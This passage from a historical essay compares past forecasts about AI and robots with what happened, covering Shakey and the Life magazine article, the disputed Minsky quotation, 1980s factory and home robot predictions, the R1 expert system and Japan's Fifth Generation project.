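A second program, PLANEX, checked the result of each action before starting the next. Raphael and colleagues were still planning the example experiment when they wrote the report. They intended to put an extra box in front of the second door while the robot was on its way. They expected the camera to detect the box and PLANEX to apply the same general plan to different doors, taking the robot around through the computer room.

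The version of Shakey that SRI completed in late 1969, a year before the *Life* article, had neither program. In *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, a lecture for a symposium in Tokyo, Raphael (1972) explained that this version carried out each plan from start to finish without checking its progress. A long, complicated plan had "virtually no chance of being successful", because the slightest error could ruin everything that followed. The computer was barely large enough for the simplest problems, and a typical task was to push three objects together.

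Even the later robot "moves very slowly", according to the report to NASA. In *Shakey*, a retrospective written partly by members of the team, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) estimate that the robot probably never traveled a total of one kilometer in its working life.

### What Darrach described

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) opens with a demonstration. A scientist types an instruction for Shakey to push a block off a platform, and the robot rolls down a corridor at "about four miles an hour", stopping to inspect the room behind each open door. It finds the platform in the fourth room, pushes a ramp into position, drives up and nudges the block off, while Darrach watches with gooseflesh.

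Shakey did perform the ramp task. Cyberneticzoo's *1967*, a page on a robot-history website, has photographs of it dated October 7, 1969. The rest of the scene is harder to believe. At four miles an hour, Shakey would have covered a kilometer in under ten minutes, and it probably traveled less than that in its lifetime. The corridor search is also doubtful. In his 1972 lecture, Raphael said that the team's newer planner still needed awkward coding tricks to express a task like going down a hall and taking a picture through every open doorway. The search may still have happened, since the researchers could have written a special program for it.

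Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that SRI was changing computers the whole time Darrach was there and "never demonstrated anything for him". In the same passage, from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI and quoted by Muehlhauser, he said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael had the project's reputation to protect, but according to the report to NASA, the team was indeed mainly installing a new computer and designing new software for it from late 1969 until early 1971. Darrach may have assembled the scene from photographs, conversations with the staff, or a film that the team had made about the 1969 version.

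Darrach made the article's grandest claim about Shakey in his own voice. "Armed with the right devices" and some basic instructions, he wrote, the robot could travel about the Moon for months without a signal from Earth, gathering rocks and laying plank bridges over crevices. He gave no date, and "the right devices" could cover almost any new equipment. Shakey needed a nearly flat floor and a computer within radio range, and it had no means of picking up rocks. Muehlhauser calls the claim an absurd exaggeration and cites the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that Shakey could barely negotiate straight corridors.

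Darrach was exaggerating ambitions that SRI did have, however. Its 1965 proposal, which Cyberneticzoo reproduces, set a long-range goal for 1970 to 1980 of developing intelligent machines that could gather information "in a hostile environment". Nils Nilsson, another of the project's leaders, later recalled that someone had thought of dropping the robot on a road in China to count tanks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*. NASA also sponsored the project, which may be where the idea of a robot on the Moon came from.

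Darrach also made plain mistakes, spelling the robot's name "Shaky" throughout and calling the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". But other parts of the article are accurate, and some are cautious. The robot did use the dark baseboards to correct its position. Darrach told readers that it understood only about 100 words of written English, that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language, and that they had trouble telling spoken words from noise.

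### The disputed Minsky quotation

According to Darrach, Minsky told him that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. Darrach wrote that many other researchers found this timetable somewhat wishful, and "Give us 15 years" was a common remark, but all those he consulted agreed that the machine would come. The two forecast periods ended in 1978 and 1985, and no machine had come close to that level of intelligence by either year.

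Minsky said in an interview published in 1997 that the quotation was "made up", and McCorduck and Crevier both report that he responded to the article with a written denial. Muehlhauser, who dates the written denial to 1970, was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy, so the evidence for it comes from people writing years later.

Minsky's account of his own views in 1970 also dates from long afterward. In the 1997 interview, he said that he had believed in "realism" and cited a remark by John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent system would take from four to 400 years. In the earliest version of the remark that Muehlhauser found, from 1977, McCarthy said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". The earliest record of Minsky endorsing the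 idea is from 1981. By then, a decade of slow progress could have made both men more cautious than they had been in 1970. McCarthy's range was also so wide that nobody could show it was too optimistic until 2477.

Minsky's writing before 1970 is much more hopeful. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". These statements make it easier to believe that he told Darrach something startling, but they don't support the date in *Life*. If a generation is about 25 years, the 1967 forecast was for 1992, 14 years after the latest date the magazine gave.

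There are also small signs that the quotation was out of character for Minsky. Electronics (1967), a trade magazine, reported that he generally avoided the word "robot" because of its sensational science-fiction associations. Darrach's own article says that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just started a two-year project to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, which seems a strange starting point if a machine that reads Shakespeare might be only three years away. Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary hadn't eaten her little lamb.

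But Minsky's group had badly underestimated a problem before. In 1966, Papert launched a project to have summer workers build a significant part of a visual system, including programs that could name the objects in a picture. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) writes that this was much harder than Papert expected.

Minsky may have offered three to eight years as a best case, or been talking about a more limited machine, and Darrach may have left out the qualification. Darrach may also have invented the quotation. Because much else in the article is doubtful, the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, and anyone who repeats it should mention Minsky's denial.

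### What other researchers expected

Early optimism is well documented even without the quotation. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that within ten years computers would become world chess champion and write music that critics would value. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978, the last year of the forecast in *Life*, machines would be designing better machines, with an explosive effect on science. So a serious researcher could publish a date that early. By 1970, however, Good had moved his estimate for a machine far more intelligent than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years.

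Darrach could also have cited respected skeptics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the field's methods in a report that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Darrach told readers that many computer scientists thought talk of computer autonomy was "hoopla", but he described most of these skeptics as engineers preoccupied with hardware, a description that fits neither Shannon nor Dreyfus.

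The 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists gives a better idea of opinion in the field than Darrach's conversations, because it put the same question to everyone:

| Expected arrival of human-level AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years (by 1992) | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years (1992 to 2022) | 32% |
| In more than 50 years (after 2022) | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The median respondent expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022. At most 27% could have agreed with "give us 15 years", let alone with three to eight. The survey came two years after the article and included some people who worked near the field rather than in it, so respondents may have been more cautious than the researchers Darrach met. They also seem not to have been asked how confident they were. Still, a reader of *Life* would have thought specialists mainly disagreed over whether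 it would take eight years or fifteen, when a large minority expected it to take more than fifty.

### The Lighthill report

In his 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, Lighthill concluded that discoveries in AI had nowhere produced the major impact that researchers had promised. One of the main causes he identified was the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A robot with ten possible actions has 100 possible two-step plans but a million six-step plans. Unless its program can rule out nearly all of them, success with a few boxes is weak evidence that it would succeed in a busier place. Darrach had made that inference when he wrote that Shakey could already work in warehouses, libraries and assembly lines "with very little change in program and equipment".

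According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, SRI's project had already ended in 1972, after its sponsors' priorities changed. Peter Hart, a member of the team, writes in the 2017 retrospective that Shakey's overall abilities never reached the "initial aspirations", although several of the methods behind it became standard. Route-finding programs still use variants of A*, a search method the team developed for the robot.

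Lighthill also described letters in which respected scientists had told him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Journalists played no part in those forecasts or in the ones Simon, Good and Minsky had published, so the expectation of human-level AI before the end of the century came from researchers. Darrach was to blame for the claim about the Moon, for the corridor scene if Raphael's account is right, and for making a confident minority sound like the whole field. He may also have been to blame for the forecast of three to eight years. Even copying the forecast in Minsky's 1967 book word for word would have misled his readers, though by a smaller margin.

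## Factory robots and household robots in the 1980s

Shakey never left its laboratory, but much simpler robots were already working in car factories when the project ended in 1972. Ten years later, factory robots were the subject of cover stories, and a few small companies had begun selling robots for the home. Forecasters made predictions about both kinds for 1990. The most careful factory forecast was 1.4 to 2.7 times the number of robots that American factories actually had. A household forecast that a national newspaper printed in 1984 was hundreds of times too high.

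### What a factory robot could do in 1980

The typical industrial robot of 1980 was a jointed arm that repeated a recorded series of movements thousands of times. To make the recording, a worker guided the arm through a job, such as a row of welds on a car door, while the controller stored the position of each joint. The robot had little or no sensing, so if a door arrived two centimeters out of place, it made every weld two centimeters off, and if no door arrived, it went through the same motions anyway. Engineers therefore surrounded it with clamps and conveyors that brought each part to exactly the same spot.

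Such a machine suited only a few jobs. In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, a study from an employment research institute in Michigan, Hunt and Hunt (1983) listed the proven uses as welding, painting and "pick-and-place" work, which means moving a part from one spot to another. Assembly was still only a promising use. Manufacturers, especially car makers, owned nearly all the robots. There were few robots overall, and Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, gives a total of 3,400 for the United States in 1980.

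### Forecasts for the factories

Hunt and Hunt estimated that American factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and would have between 50,000 and 100,000 by 1990, which meant growth of roughly 30% to 40% a year. They started from recorded sales (2,100 robots, worth $150 million, in 1981), interviewed manufacturers and users, and worked out which occupations the machines could take over. They also reviewed other forecasts, including one by General Motors and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The industry's trade association, the Robot Institute of America, expected 75,000 to 100,000. According to Hunt and Hunt, even the most optimistic experts in the industry foresaw no more than 150,000.

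The general press gave a different impression. Within about a year, Time, Newsweek, Fortune, Business Week and the Wall Street Journal all ran cover stories or special reports on robots. Newsweek printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be making industrial robots in 1990, which Hunt and Hunt pointed out was more than the whole American motor vehicle industry employed at the time. The article drew on the work of the forecasters Cetron and O'Toole, who elsewhere predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, or ten for each robot if the country had 150,000 robots.

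Robot manufacturers stood to gain from excitement about robots, yet they complained to Hunt and Hunt about "off-the-wall" predictions in the popular media. Hunt and Hunt also thought that politicians were being misled, and gave the example of a speech in which the Secretary of Labor said that by 1990 half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists.

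Journalists did less badly when they forecast the number of robots. In *Industrial Robots*, Breskin predicted in his own voice that American factories would have 100,000 to 200,000 robots by 1990. The lower figure matches the top of Hunt and Hunt's range.

### The count in 1990

The closest thing to an official result in the press is a figure of 37,000 industrial robots in the United States, from *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times published in September 1991. The report gave no date for the count, so the total for 1990 may have been slightly lower. The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* found that American robot companies employed 1,345 people in 1989.

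| Forecast for the United States in 1990 | Predicted | Nearest count | Predicted ÷ counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots (Hunt and Hunt) | 50,000–100,000 | 37,000 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Factory robots (Robot Institute of America) | 75,000–100,000 | 37,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Factory robots (Breskin) | 100,000–200,000 | 37,000 | 2.7–5.4 |
| People making robots (estimate in Newsweek) | 800,000 | 1,345 | about 600 |

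Halfway through the forecast period, Hunt and Hunt's forecast would have looked too low. Steady growth toward their range would have given the United States about 15,000 to 19,000 robots at the end of 1985, and Tani gives 20,000. He found that the number of robots per factory worker had been growing by about 47% a year across Japan, the United States and four European countries. If that rate had continued and factory employment had not changed, the United States would have had some 137,000 robots in 1990. Forecasts that extend a trend did best in Fye and colleagues' study, but this trend ended almost as soon as Tani had measured it. The American total grew by only about 13% a year from 1985 to 1990.

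One reason was that the industry depended on a few big customers. Nearly half the robots in American factories belonged to car makers and their suppliers. When car sales slowed, GMFanuc, the largest seller of robots in the United States, lost $90 million in orders, and its sales fell to $103 million in 1987, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The U.S. Commerce Department also blamed early American robots for being "often too complicated" and buyers for expecting unrealistic gains in productivity. American manufacturers could also hire semi-skilled workers for less than a robot cost, which was harder in Japan, Sweden and West Germany, where labor was short.

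The slump was worse for companies that made robots than for factories that used them. According to the U.S. Commerce Department, shipments by American robot manufacturers fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, from $225.5 million to $150.6 million. Over the same years, imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Shipments and imports together rose from $314 million to $332 million, before subtracting exports. American factories kept buying robots at about the same rate, but the forecasts would have come true only if they had bought many more each year.

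Robot numbers reached the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range about four years late. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reported a trade association estimate of 53,000 robots at work in the United States. Fye and colleagues' rule allows a seven-year forecast a margin of about two years, so Hunt and Hunt's forecast fails on timing.

### Japan, the world and the years since

Newspapers often compared the number of robots in the United States and Japan. The Los Angeles Times reported 176,000 robots in Japan and 37,000 in the United States. Part of the difference arose because Japan used a broader definition of a robot. Its industry association included manual manipulators, which a person steers directly, and "fixed sequence" machines, which repeat one set series of movements. Other countries classed both as ordinary automatic machinery.

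Tani removed these two types, which fall outside the international definition, to make the figures comparable. Japan still had 93,000 robots in 1985, against 20,000 in the United States. A stricter count, limited to the more advanced types that Japanese companies had shipped within Japan since 1978, came to 65,513. That was almost a third lower, but still more than three times the US total.

Later figures also conflict. WardsAuto reported at the start of 1995 that Japan had about 370,000 robots, seven times as many as the United States. That is more than double the figure for Japan in the Los Angeles Times less than four years earlier. Growth alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000), a summary of figures from the United Nations and the industry federation IFR, shows Japan's yearly supply of robots falling from 60,000 in 1990 to under 30,000 in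 1994, and many of the new machines replaced old ones. The newspaper's figure was probably out of date or used a narrower definition.

The same UN summary puts worldwide sales in 1990 at over 81,000 robots, about three quarters of them in Japan. The number in use worldwide at the end of that year has to be estimated from later figures. *Industrial Robots* (Yildirim, 1996) reports a UN and IFR total of 610,000 at the end of 1993, after growth of 6% in 1993, 8% in 1992, and between 16% and 23% a year in the preceding boom. Working back at those rates gives roughly 430,000 to 460,000 robots at the end of 1990.

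The federation's latest total, 5 million at the end of 2025, is about eleven times as large, a growth rate of 7% a year. The number of robots in American factories grew similarly, from 37,000 to about 293,000 at the end of 2019, according to IFR figures in The Robot Report, a trade publication. The world rate may be slightly understated because Japan counted robots more strictly after 2000. Hunt and Hunt correctly expected robots to spread gradually, but they forecast much faster growth in the 1980s than actually occurred.

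### Robots for the home

The personal robots on sale in the early 1980s were small computers on wheels. *Personal robots* (McComb, 1983), a review in the computer hobbyist magazine Creative Computing, compared their intelligence to that of a six- to nine-month-old baby.

Heath, a company known for electronics kits, sold HERO-1 for $1,500 unassembled or $2,500 assembled. The robot stood 20 inches high, had an arm that could lift one pound, and could detect an intruder up to 15 feet away. Its owner entered every movement on a keypad or steered it with a wired control. What Heath called voice recognition counted syllables. An owner could program the robot to choose between Coke and 7-Up on request, but it would also respond to "Mountain Dew" with 7-Up because both names have three syllables.

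The RB5X, made by RB Robot in Colorado, cost $1,495. It drove around a room, backed away when one of its eight bumpers hit something, and gradually learned which responses worked. When its battery ran low, it looked for a strip of white tape on the floor and followed the tape to its charger. Buyers could add an arm or a vacuum attachment.

Topo, the cheapest at $495, had no onboard computer and was controlled by the owner's home computer over a wireless link. Nolan Bushnell, the founder of the video game company Atari, backed its maker, Androbot. Androbot also advertised a more advanced robot, B.O.B., that would fetch a can of beer, but the company folded before selling any, according to *Robotic, But Lovable* (Ohno, 2018).

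The most advanced household robot was Gemini, which Arctec released in 1985 at $8,995. It kept a map of the house, plugged itself in, obeyed spoken commands, sang and recited poetry, but it had no arm.

Even the robots with arms were little help around the house. Ackerman's 2018 retrospective, *Social Home Robots*, notes that commercials showed them carrying things and pouring drinks, but not the person who had first put the object on the tray or in the gripper. Michael Fowler, an engineer on the Gemini robot, told Ohno that people would ask what it could do and then scoff at the answer, because they wanted a machine that washed dishes and clothes.

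### From 4,000 to 4 million in six years

In the Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house* (April 13, 1984), J. M. Cabet said that American homes had about 4,000 personal robots and would have 4 to 5 million by 1990, or one in about 5% of households. Cabet chaired a firm that did consulting and research for high-technology companies, which stood to gain if people believed him. To reach even the lower figure, the number of robots would have had to more than triple every year for six years. The factory forecasts, which also proved too high, had assumed growth of 30% to 40%.

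The Christian Science Monitor added some exaggeration of its own to Cabet's forecast. It told readers that robots could already help with light cleaning, "even to the point of seeking out dusty areas to vacuum". RB5X could vacuum a room if someone had fitted the attachment and written a suitable program, but McComb's detailed description of its sensors mentions none that could detect dust. The newspaper also suggested that an owner could tell some robots to bring a morning drink "with sugar only", which was well beyond the ability of a machine that counted syllables.

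The article also contained warnings. It opened with a Denver lawyer who had paid about $1,600 for a robot and admitted that it "doesn't really help much at this point". The reporter agreed that the robots on sale were not yet useful around the house. A careful reader could have concluded that they were toys sold for the price of a good appliance. Visitors to the industry's first big congress, held in Albuquerque that month, seem to have had similar doubts. According to a report that Ohno quotes, they asked "time and time again" what the robots did.

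Ohno gives sales figures of 14,000 for HERO-1, 800 for RB5X, 120 for the first version of Topo (out of 650 made) and about 60 for Gemini, a total of roughly 15,000. Cabet's forecast was 270 to 330 times as large.

That comparison understates Cabet's error because it includes robots that did not go to private homes. In 1988, a Heath employee told the Los Angeles Times that the company had sold 14,000 robots across two models, mostly to universities and vocational schools. If fewer than half of Heath's robots went to private homes, the four machines together reached fewer than 8,000 households, and even the lower forecast was more than 500 times too high. On the other hand, the list leaves out later versions of Topo and the products of smaller companies. Even if those had raised the total to 150,000, ten times the known sales, Cabet's forecast would still have been more than 25 times too high.

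### Orders and analogies

The people who forecast factory robots could do a sum that their customers were also doing. A manufacturer knows what a welder costs per year and can work out how soon a robot will pay for itself:

payback time = installed cost ÷ (yearly wages saved − yearly running costs)

Suppose a welding robot costs $150,000 to buy and install, needs $10,000 a year in maintenance and power, and replaces two workers who cost $30,000 a year each. It pays for itself in three years. (Hunt and Hunt also forecast two jobs lost per robot, with 50,000 to 100,000 robots eliminating 100,000 to 200,000 jobs.) If the robot breaks down so often that one worker has to stay and watch it, the payback time rises to seven and a half years, and the manufacturer probably won't order another. The forecasters had real prices, wages and orders to work with, and they went wrong mainly by assuming that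 the robots would perform as promised and that car makers would keep buying them.

Falling prices later helped factories adopt robots. According to *Technical reports* (1999), a summary of UN statistics in the journal *Kybernetes*, the average price of a robot in the United States fell by 21% between 1990 and 1997, and the number American factories installed each year almost tripled.

Nobody could make the same calculation for a household robot, because it didn't replace paid work or even save its owner much time. The Christian Science Monitor gave no basis for Cabet's number beyond the growing list of conferences and companies. Many in the business relied instead on an analogy with the personal computer, which had gone in a few years from an awkward kit for hobbyists to a major industry. "Personal robotics is where personal computers were in the early-to-mid 70's," McComb wrote. He thought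 programs for vacuuming or home security might, in perhaps three to five years, do for robots what the word processor WordStar and the spreadsheet VisiCalc had done for computers.

The analogy was only partly sound. Early home computers were also expensive, limited and hard to use, and skeptics had asked what they were for. But a spreadsheet works the same way in every house, and a computer needs only better software to take on new office work. A robot that can't pick up a wet plate needs better hands and eyes, and those were improving much more slowly than computer chips. Joseph Engelberger, who had founded the first company to make industrial robots, described the difficulty at the Albuquerque congress by asking people to imagine picking up chopsticks while wearing a mitten, with the other hand tied behind their back and petroleum jelly on their glasses.

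Robot prices didn't collapse as computer prices did, either. Ackerman found in 2018 that interactive home robots were only somewhat cheaper than in the 1980s. Another weakness was that McComb compared robots only with products that had succeeded. McComb also mentioned digital watches and pocket calculators, whose prices had dropped as they became popular. A forecaster who compares a new gadget only with past successes will nearly always expect it to succeed.

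Some of the press made a similar mistake by judging a robot by its maker's earlier success. In 1983 the business magazine Inc. told its readers that a person "would need long odds to bet against Topo", a robot from Nolan Bushnell's company Androbot, because Bushnell had been right about the video game Pong. Androbot was projecting $25 million in sales in 1984.

### The failed market in 1988

Four years after Cabet's forecast, the Los Angeles Times' *At Home With Robots* reported that the market for personal robots had fizzled. "Everyone went broke," Engelberger told the newspaper. He blamed high prices and the robots' limited repertoire of tricks and games. Bela Gold, a professor of technology and management, said that widespread use of such machines "doesn't make economic sense".

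Most of the article, however, covered Engelberger's next forecast. His company planned to produce a two-armed servant called Homebot by 1991, at about $50,000. It would cook, clean the bathroom, shovel snow and repair the refrigerator. He predicted that buyers would be choosing between the robot and another Mercedes in 1991, and between the robot and a Volkswagen by 1997. The headline writer dropped the conditions and announced androids that "will" dust, scrub and do windows.

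Engelberger had better grounds than Cabet. He had already created one robot industry, and six large companies were paying for his research. A robot from his company was delivering meals in a Connecticut hospital and finding its own way along the corridors, though this is far easier than cooking a meal. He had also asked potential customers what a built-in, 24-hour robot servant would be worth to them in a new house. Manufacturing engineers said $39,000 on average, company presidents $42,000 and retired couples $47,000. All three figures were below the planned price, and the respondents were valuing a servant that didn't exist yet.

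The *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* estimated that there were at least about 5,000 service robots worldwide at the end of 1998, a year after Homebot was supposed to cost as little as a Volkswagen. That figure included professional and domestic machines but not cheap entertainment robots. Household robots were still listed as an area for future growth, and the UN summary suggested that within ten to fifteen years they could spread as the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet had done. Robot vacuum cleaners later sold in the millions, but they could do much less than the servant Engelberger had described.

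## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Household robots of the 1980s failed largely because they couldn't see or handle ordinary objects. Expert systems, the rule-based programs that companies began buying in the early 1980s, didn't need these abilities because people typed in the facts. The best-known expert system saved its owner millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan's government started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer around methods similar to those of expert systems. The project produced working computers, but few of the abilities its planners had described.

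### How an expert system works

An expert system has a list of IF–THEN rules and a separate program, the *inference engine*, that compares the rules with the known facts. When the facts satisfy a rule's conditions, the engine applies the rule. This usually adds a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule. An invented system for checking computer orders might have three rules:

1. IF the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, THEN add a controller.
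2. IF a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the controller there.
3. IF a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, THEN add a cabinet.

The rules can handle an order without anyone having written a procedure for it. If a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose only cabinet is full, rule 1 adds a controller. Rule 2 doesn't apply yet because there is no free slot for the controller, so rule 3 adds a second cabinet. Rule 2 then puts the controller in a slot there.

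Then the manufacturer releases a drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 will add an unneeded controller to every order for the new drive, and rule 3 may add a cabinet to hold it. Somebody has to notice the mistake, find the rule that caused it and write an exception that doesn't break the other rules. That takes a minute with three rules, but a system with thousands of rules and a changing product line needs a permanent staff.

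The program also can't detect an order that its rules don't cover. If the customer plans to install the computer on a ship with narrow hatches, the three rules will allow a cabinet that can't be carried aboard. Researchers call this weakness *brittleness*. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists brittleness, the cost of maintenance and the inability to learn among the reasons people came to regard expert systems as a failed technology.

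### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, could choose from hundreds of components, and their orders often left out essential parts or included incompatible ones. Technical editors checked each order by hand. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee, says that this caused a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate the work had failed. John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, then wrote R1, which Digital called XCON. It added missing parts to an order and drew diagrams showing technicians where everything went.

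In *R1*, McDermott (1980) reports a formal test of the system in late 1979. Six experts examined R1's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and traced the errors to 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, R1 configured the same 50 orders properly, which shows only that the repairs worked. Digital was satisfied enough to use R1 on more than 500 further orders in the first half of 1980, but McDermott gives no error rate for them.

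Configuring computers suited the method unusually well. R1 needed about 800 steps for a typical order, and on average three different rules could follow any given rule. If a program chose blindly among three rules at each step, the number of possible sequences would be 382 digits long, which is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described in 1973. But at almost every step, the facts already determined an acceptable next move, so R1 rarely had to backtrack. Its success was therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for jobs in which a specialist has to guess and change course.

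Estimates of the savings vary. An AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says R1 was saving Digital about $40 million a year by 1986. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from around 1987, puts the figure at $25 million a year, and some later accounts give $40 million as the total for six years. Digital also sold computers to AI developers, so it had a commercial reason to publicize a high figure. Even the lowest estimate is nearly $7 million a year, before subtracting upkeep.

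Upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system, according to Polit. The engineers Digital assigned to maintain R1 had little training in AI and didn't know the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. R1 had about 750 rules when it arrived in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later. Digital eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people to support such systems.

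### Fortune's doubts and Time's optimism

*Fortune*'s 1982 article opened with the question of whether AI was close to a breakthrough and ended with a section on exaggeration. As Muehlhauser quotes it, the article warned of the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple success is the first step toward a practical intelligent machine. It predicted that computer thought would need several breakthroughs and many more years to rise "above the idiot level". Patrick Winston of MIT admitted in the article that researchers had exaggerated more and more when money was hard to get.

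The same writer returned to the subject in 1984, when expert systems had become "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering". He or she forecast that systems that routinely outperformed human experts would be "much rarer than the hoopla suggests". The article also reported the view of Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, that the new products mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The forecast has held up well. R1 was the kind of very specialized application in which the writer expected expert systems to outperform people.

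The two articles show that a leading business magazine printed skepticism during the boom, but they had the same writer and can't show that skepticism was common. Time's coverage a few years later was more enthusiastic, with the subheading "Suddenly, artificial intelligence produces some results". It reported that the chemical company DuPont had 200 systems and IBM had 50. The managers in charge of the companies' AI programs expected DuPont to have 2,000 by 1990 and IBM's number to double every year for the next few years. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, DuPont had only 100 systems in use in 1988, plus 500 in development. If that is right, DuPont would have needed twenty times as many systems in use within two years to meet its forecast, but the two sources may have counted different things.

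Time also wrongly described R1 as a tool to help salespeople choose parts, which was the job of a companion program, XSEL. But the magazine did report that systems like R1 had drawbacks, such as searching "blindly" through their rules.

### The plan for a Fifth Generation

Japanese planners presented the Fifth Generation project at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The name implied a break with four earlier generations of computers, which engineers distinguished by their electronic components. JIPDEC (1982), a summary from the nonprofit center that organized the planning, predicted that the new computers would be in wide use in the 1990s. They would accept speech and pictures, converse in everyday language, and learn and draw inferences "just like" people. Their intelligence would "approach that of a human being". The planners also hoped the computers would help Japan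 save energy, care for an aging population and raise productivity in farming.

The work went to a new research institute, ICOT, which built its computers around *logic programming*, in which people state facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them, much as an expert system does. ICOT wanted many processors to do this at once. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

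Japan undertook the project partly to improve its reputation. *The fifth generation project*, a trip report in Communications of the ACM, explains that Japan wanted to refute the accusation that it used foreign knowledge without contributing any of its own. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck presented the project to American readers as a threat in their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. Feigenbaum knew the plans well because he had lectured at the Tokyo conference, but he was also a pioneer of expert systems and a founder of companies that sold them, so he stood to gain if Americans took the challenge seriously.

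Governments and companies took the Fifth Generation plan seriously years before ICOT had a finished machine. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the United States formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

### Four aims and their results

JIPDEC's list of required abilities includes no error rates or vocabulary sizes, so the tests in this table are deliberately lenient.

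| Stated aim | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-generation computers in wide use | Regular use outside research laboratories in the 1990s | Failed |
| Conversation in everyday language | A product that untrained people could use for general requests by 1999 | Failed |
| Multilingual translating machines | On sale or freely available by 1999 | Partly met, by others |
| New machines for logical inference | A working prototype by the end of the project | Met |

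The first two forecasts are easy to judge. ICOT's machines remained research equipment, and computers that could hold a general conversation reached the public about forty years after the project began. The translation forecast is harder to judge. By the late 1990s anyone with an internet connection could get a rough machine translation, but the companies that provided it had not used ICOT's computers. ICOT's own claims were already modest by then. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987), by one of the project's leaders, described the project as a source of "basic technologies" for future translation systems.

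ICOT demonstrated working inference machines in 1992. ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, prepared for that occasion, described the goal as a new technology that used logic programming to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing. A computer could meet that goal without understanding speech.

Opinions of the project therefore depended on which aims people had in mind. The Los Angeles Times (October 1989) reported specialists' view that it had "veered off" from artificial intelligence into parallel processing and logic programming. In the same article, Ewing Lusk, an advanced computing specialist at Argonne National Laboratory, said the Japanese were "pretty much on track". Tärnlund, one of the foreign researchers who contributed to the project's final *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, called the project an "outstanding success". He wrote this in his acknowledgments, while thanking the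 project's leaders for workshops they had held together, so it is better evidence of goodwill than of success against the aims of 1981.

### The 1984 panel

Researchers were nervous about the boom well before it ended. At the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), records his worst-case scenario for five years later. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". Japan would abandon the Fifth Generation, every startup would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but added that he didn't think it was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

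Schank was more worried, but about big business rather than journalists, whom he considered "completely and utterly irrelevant". Large companies were setting up AI groups, many of whose staff had only read a book on the subject. He expected that when those groups disappointed their employers, company presidents would complain to senior defense officials, who controlled much of the field's money.

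John McDermott, who had written R1, doubted that disappointment would have such consequences. The customers he met often expected less of AI than he did, and he thought people who received a useful but imperfect program would simply become better informed. When an audience member asked him to name successful systems besides R1, he listed several but said he didn't know how much the companies outside Digital used theirs or how much they saved by using them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, predicted a shakeout among expert-system companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow.

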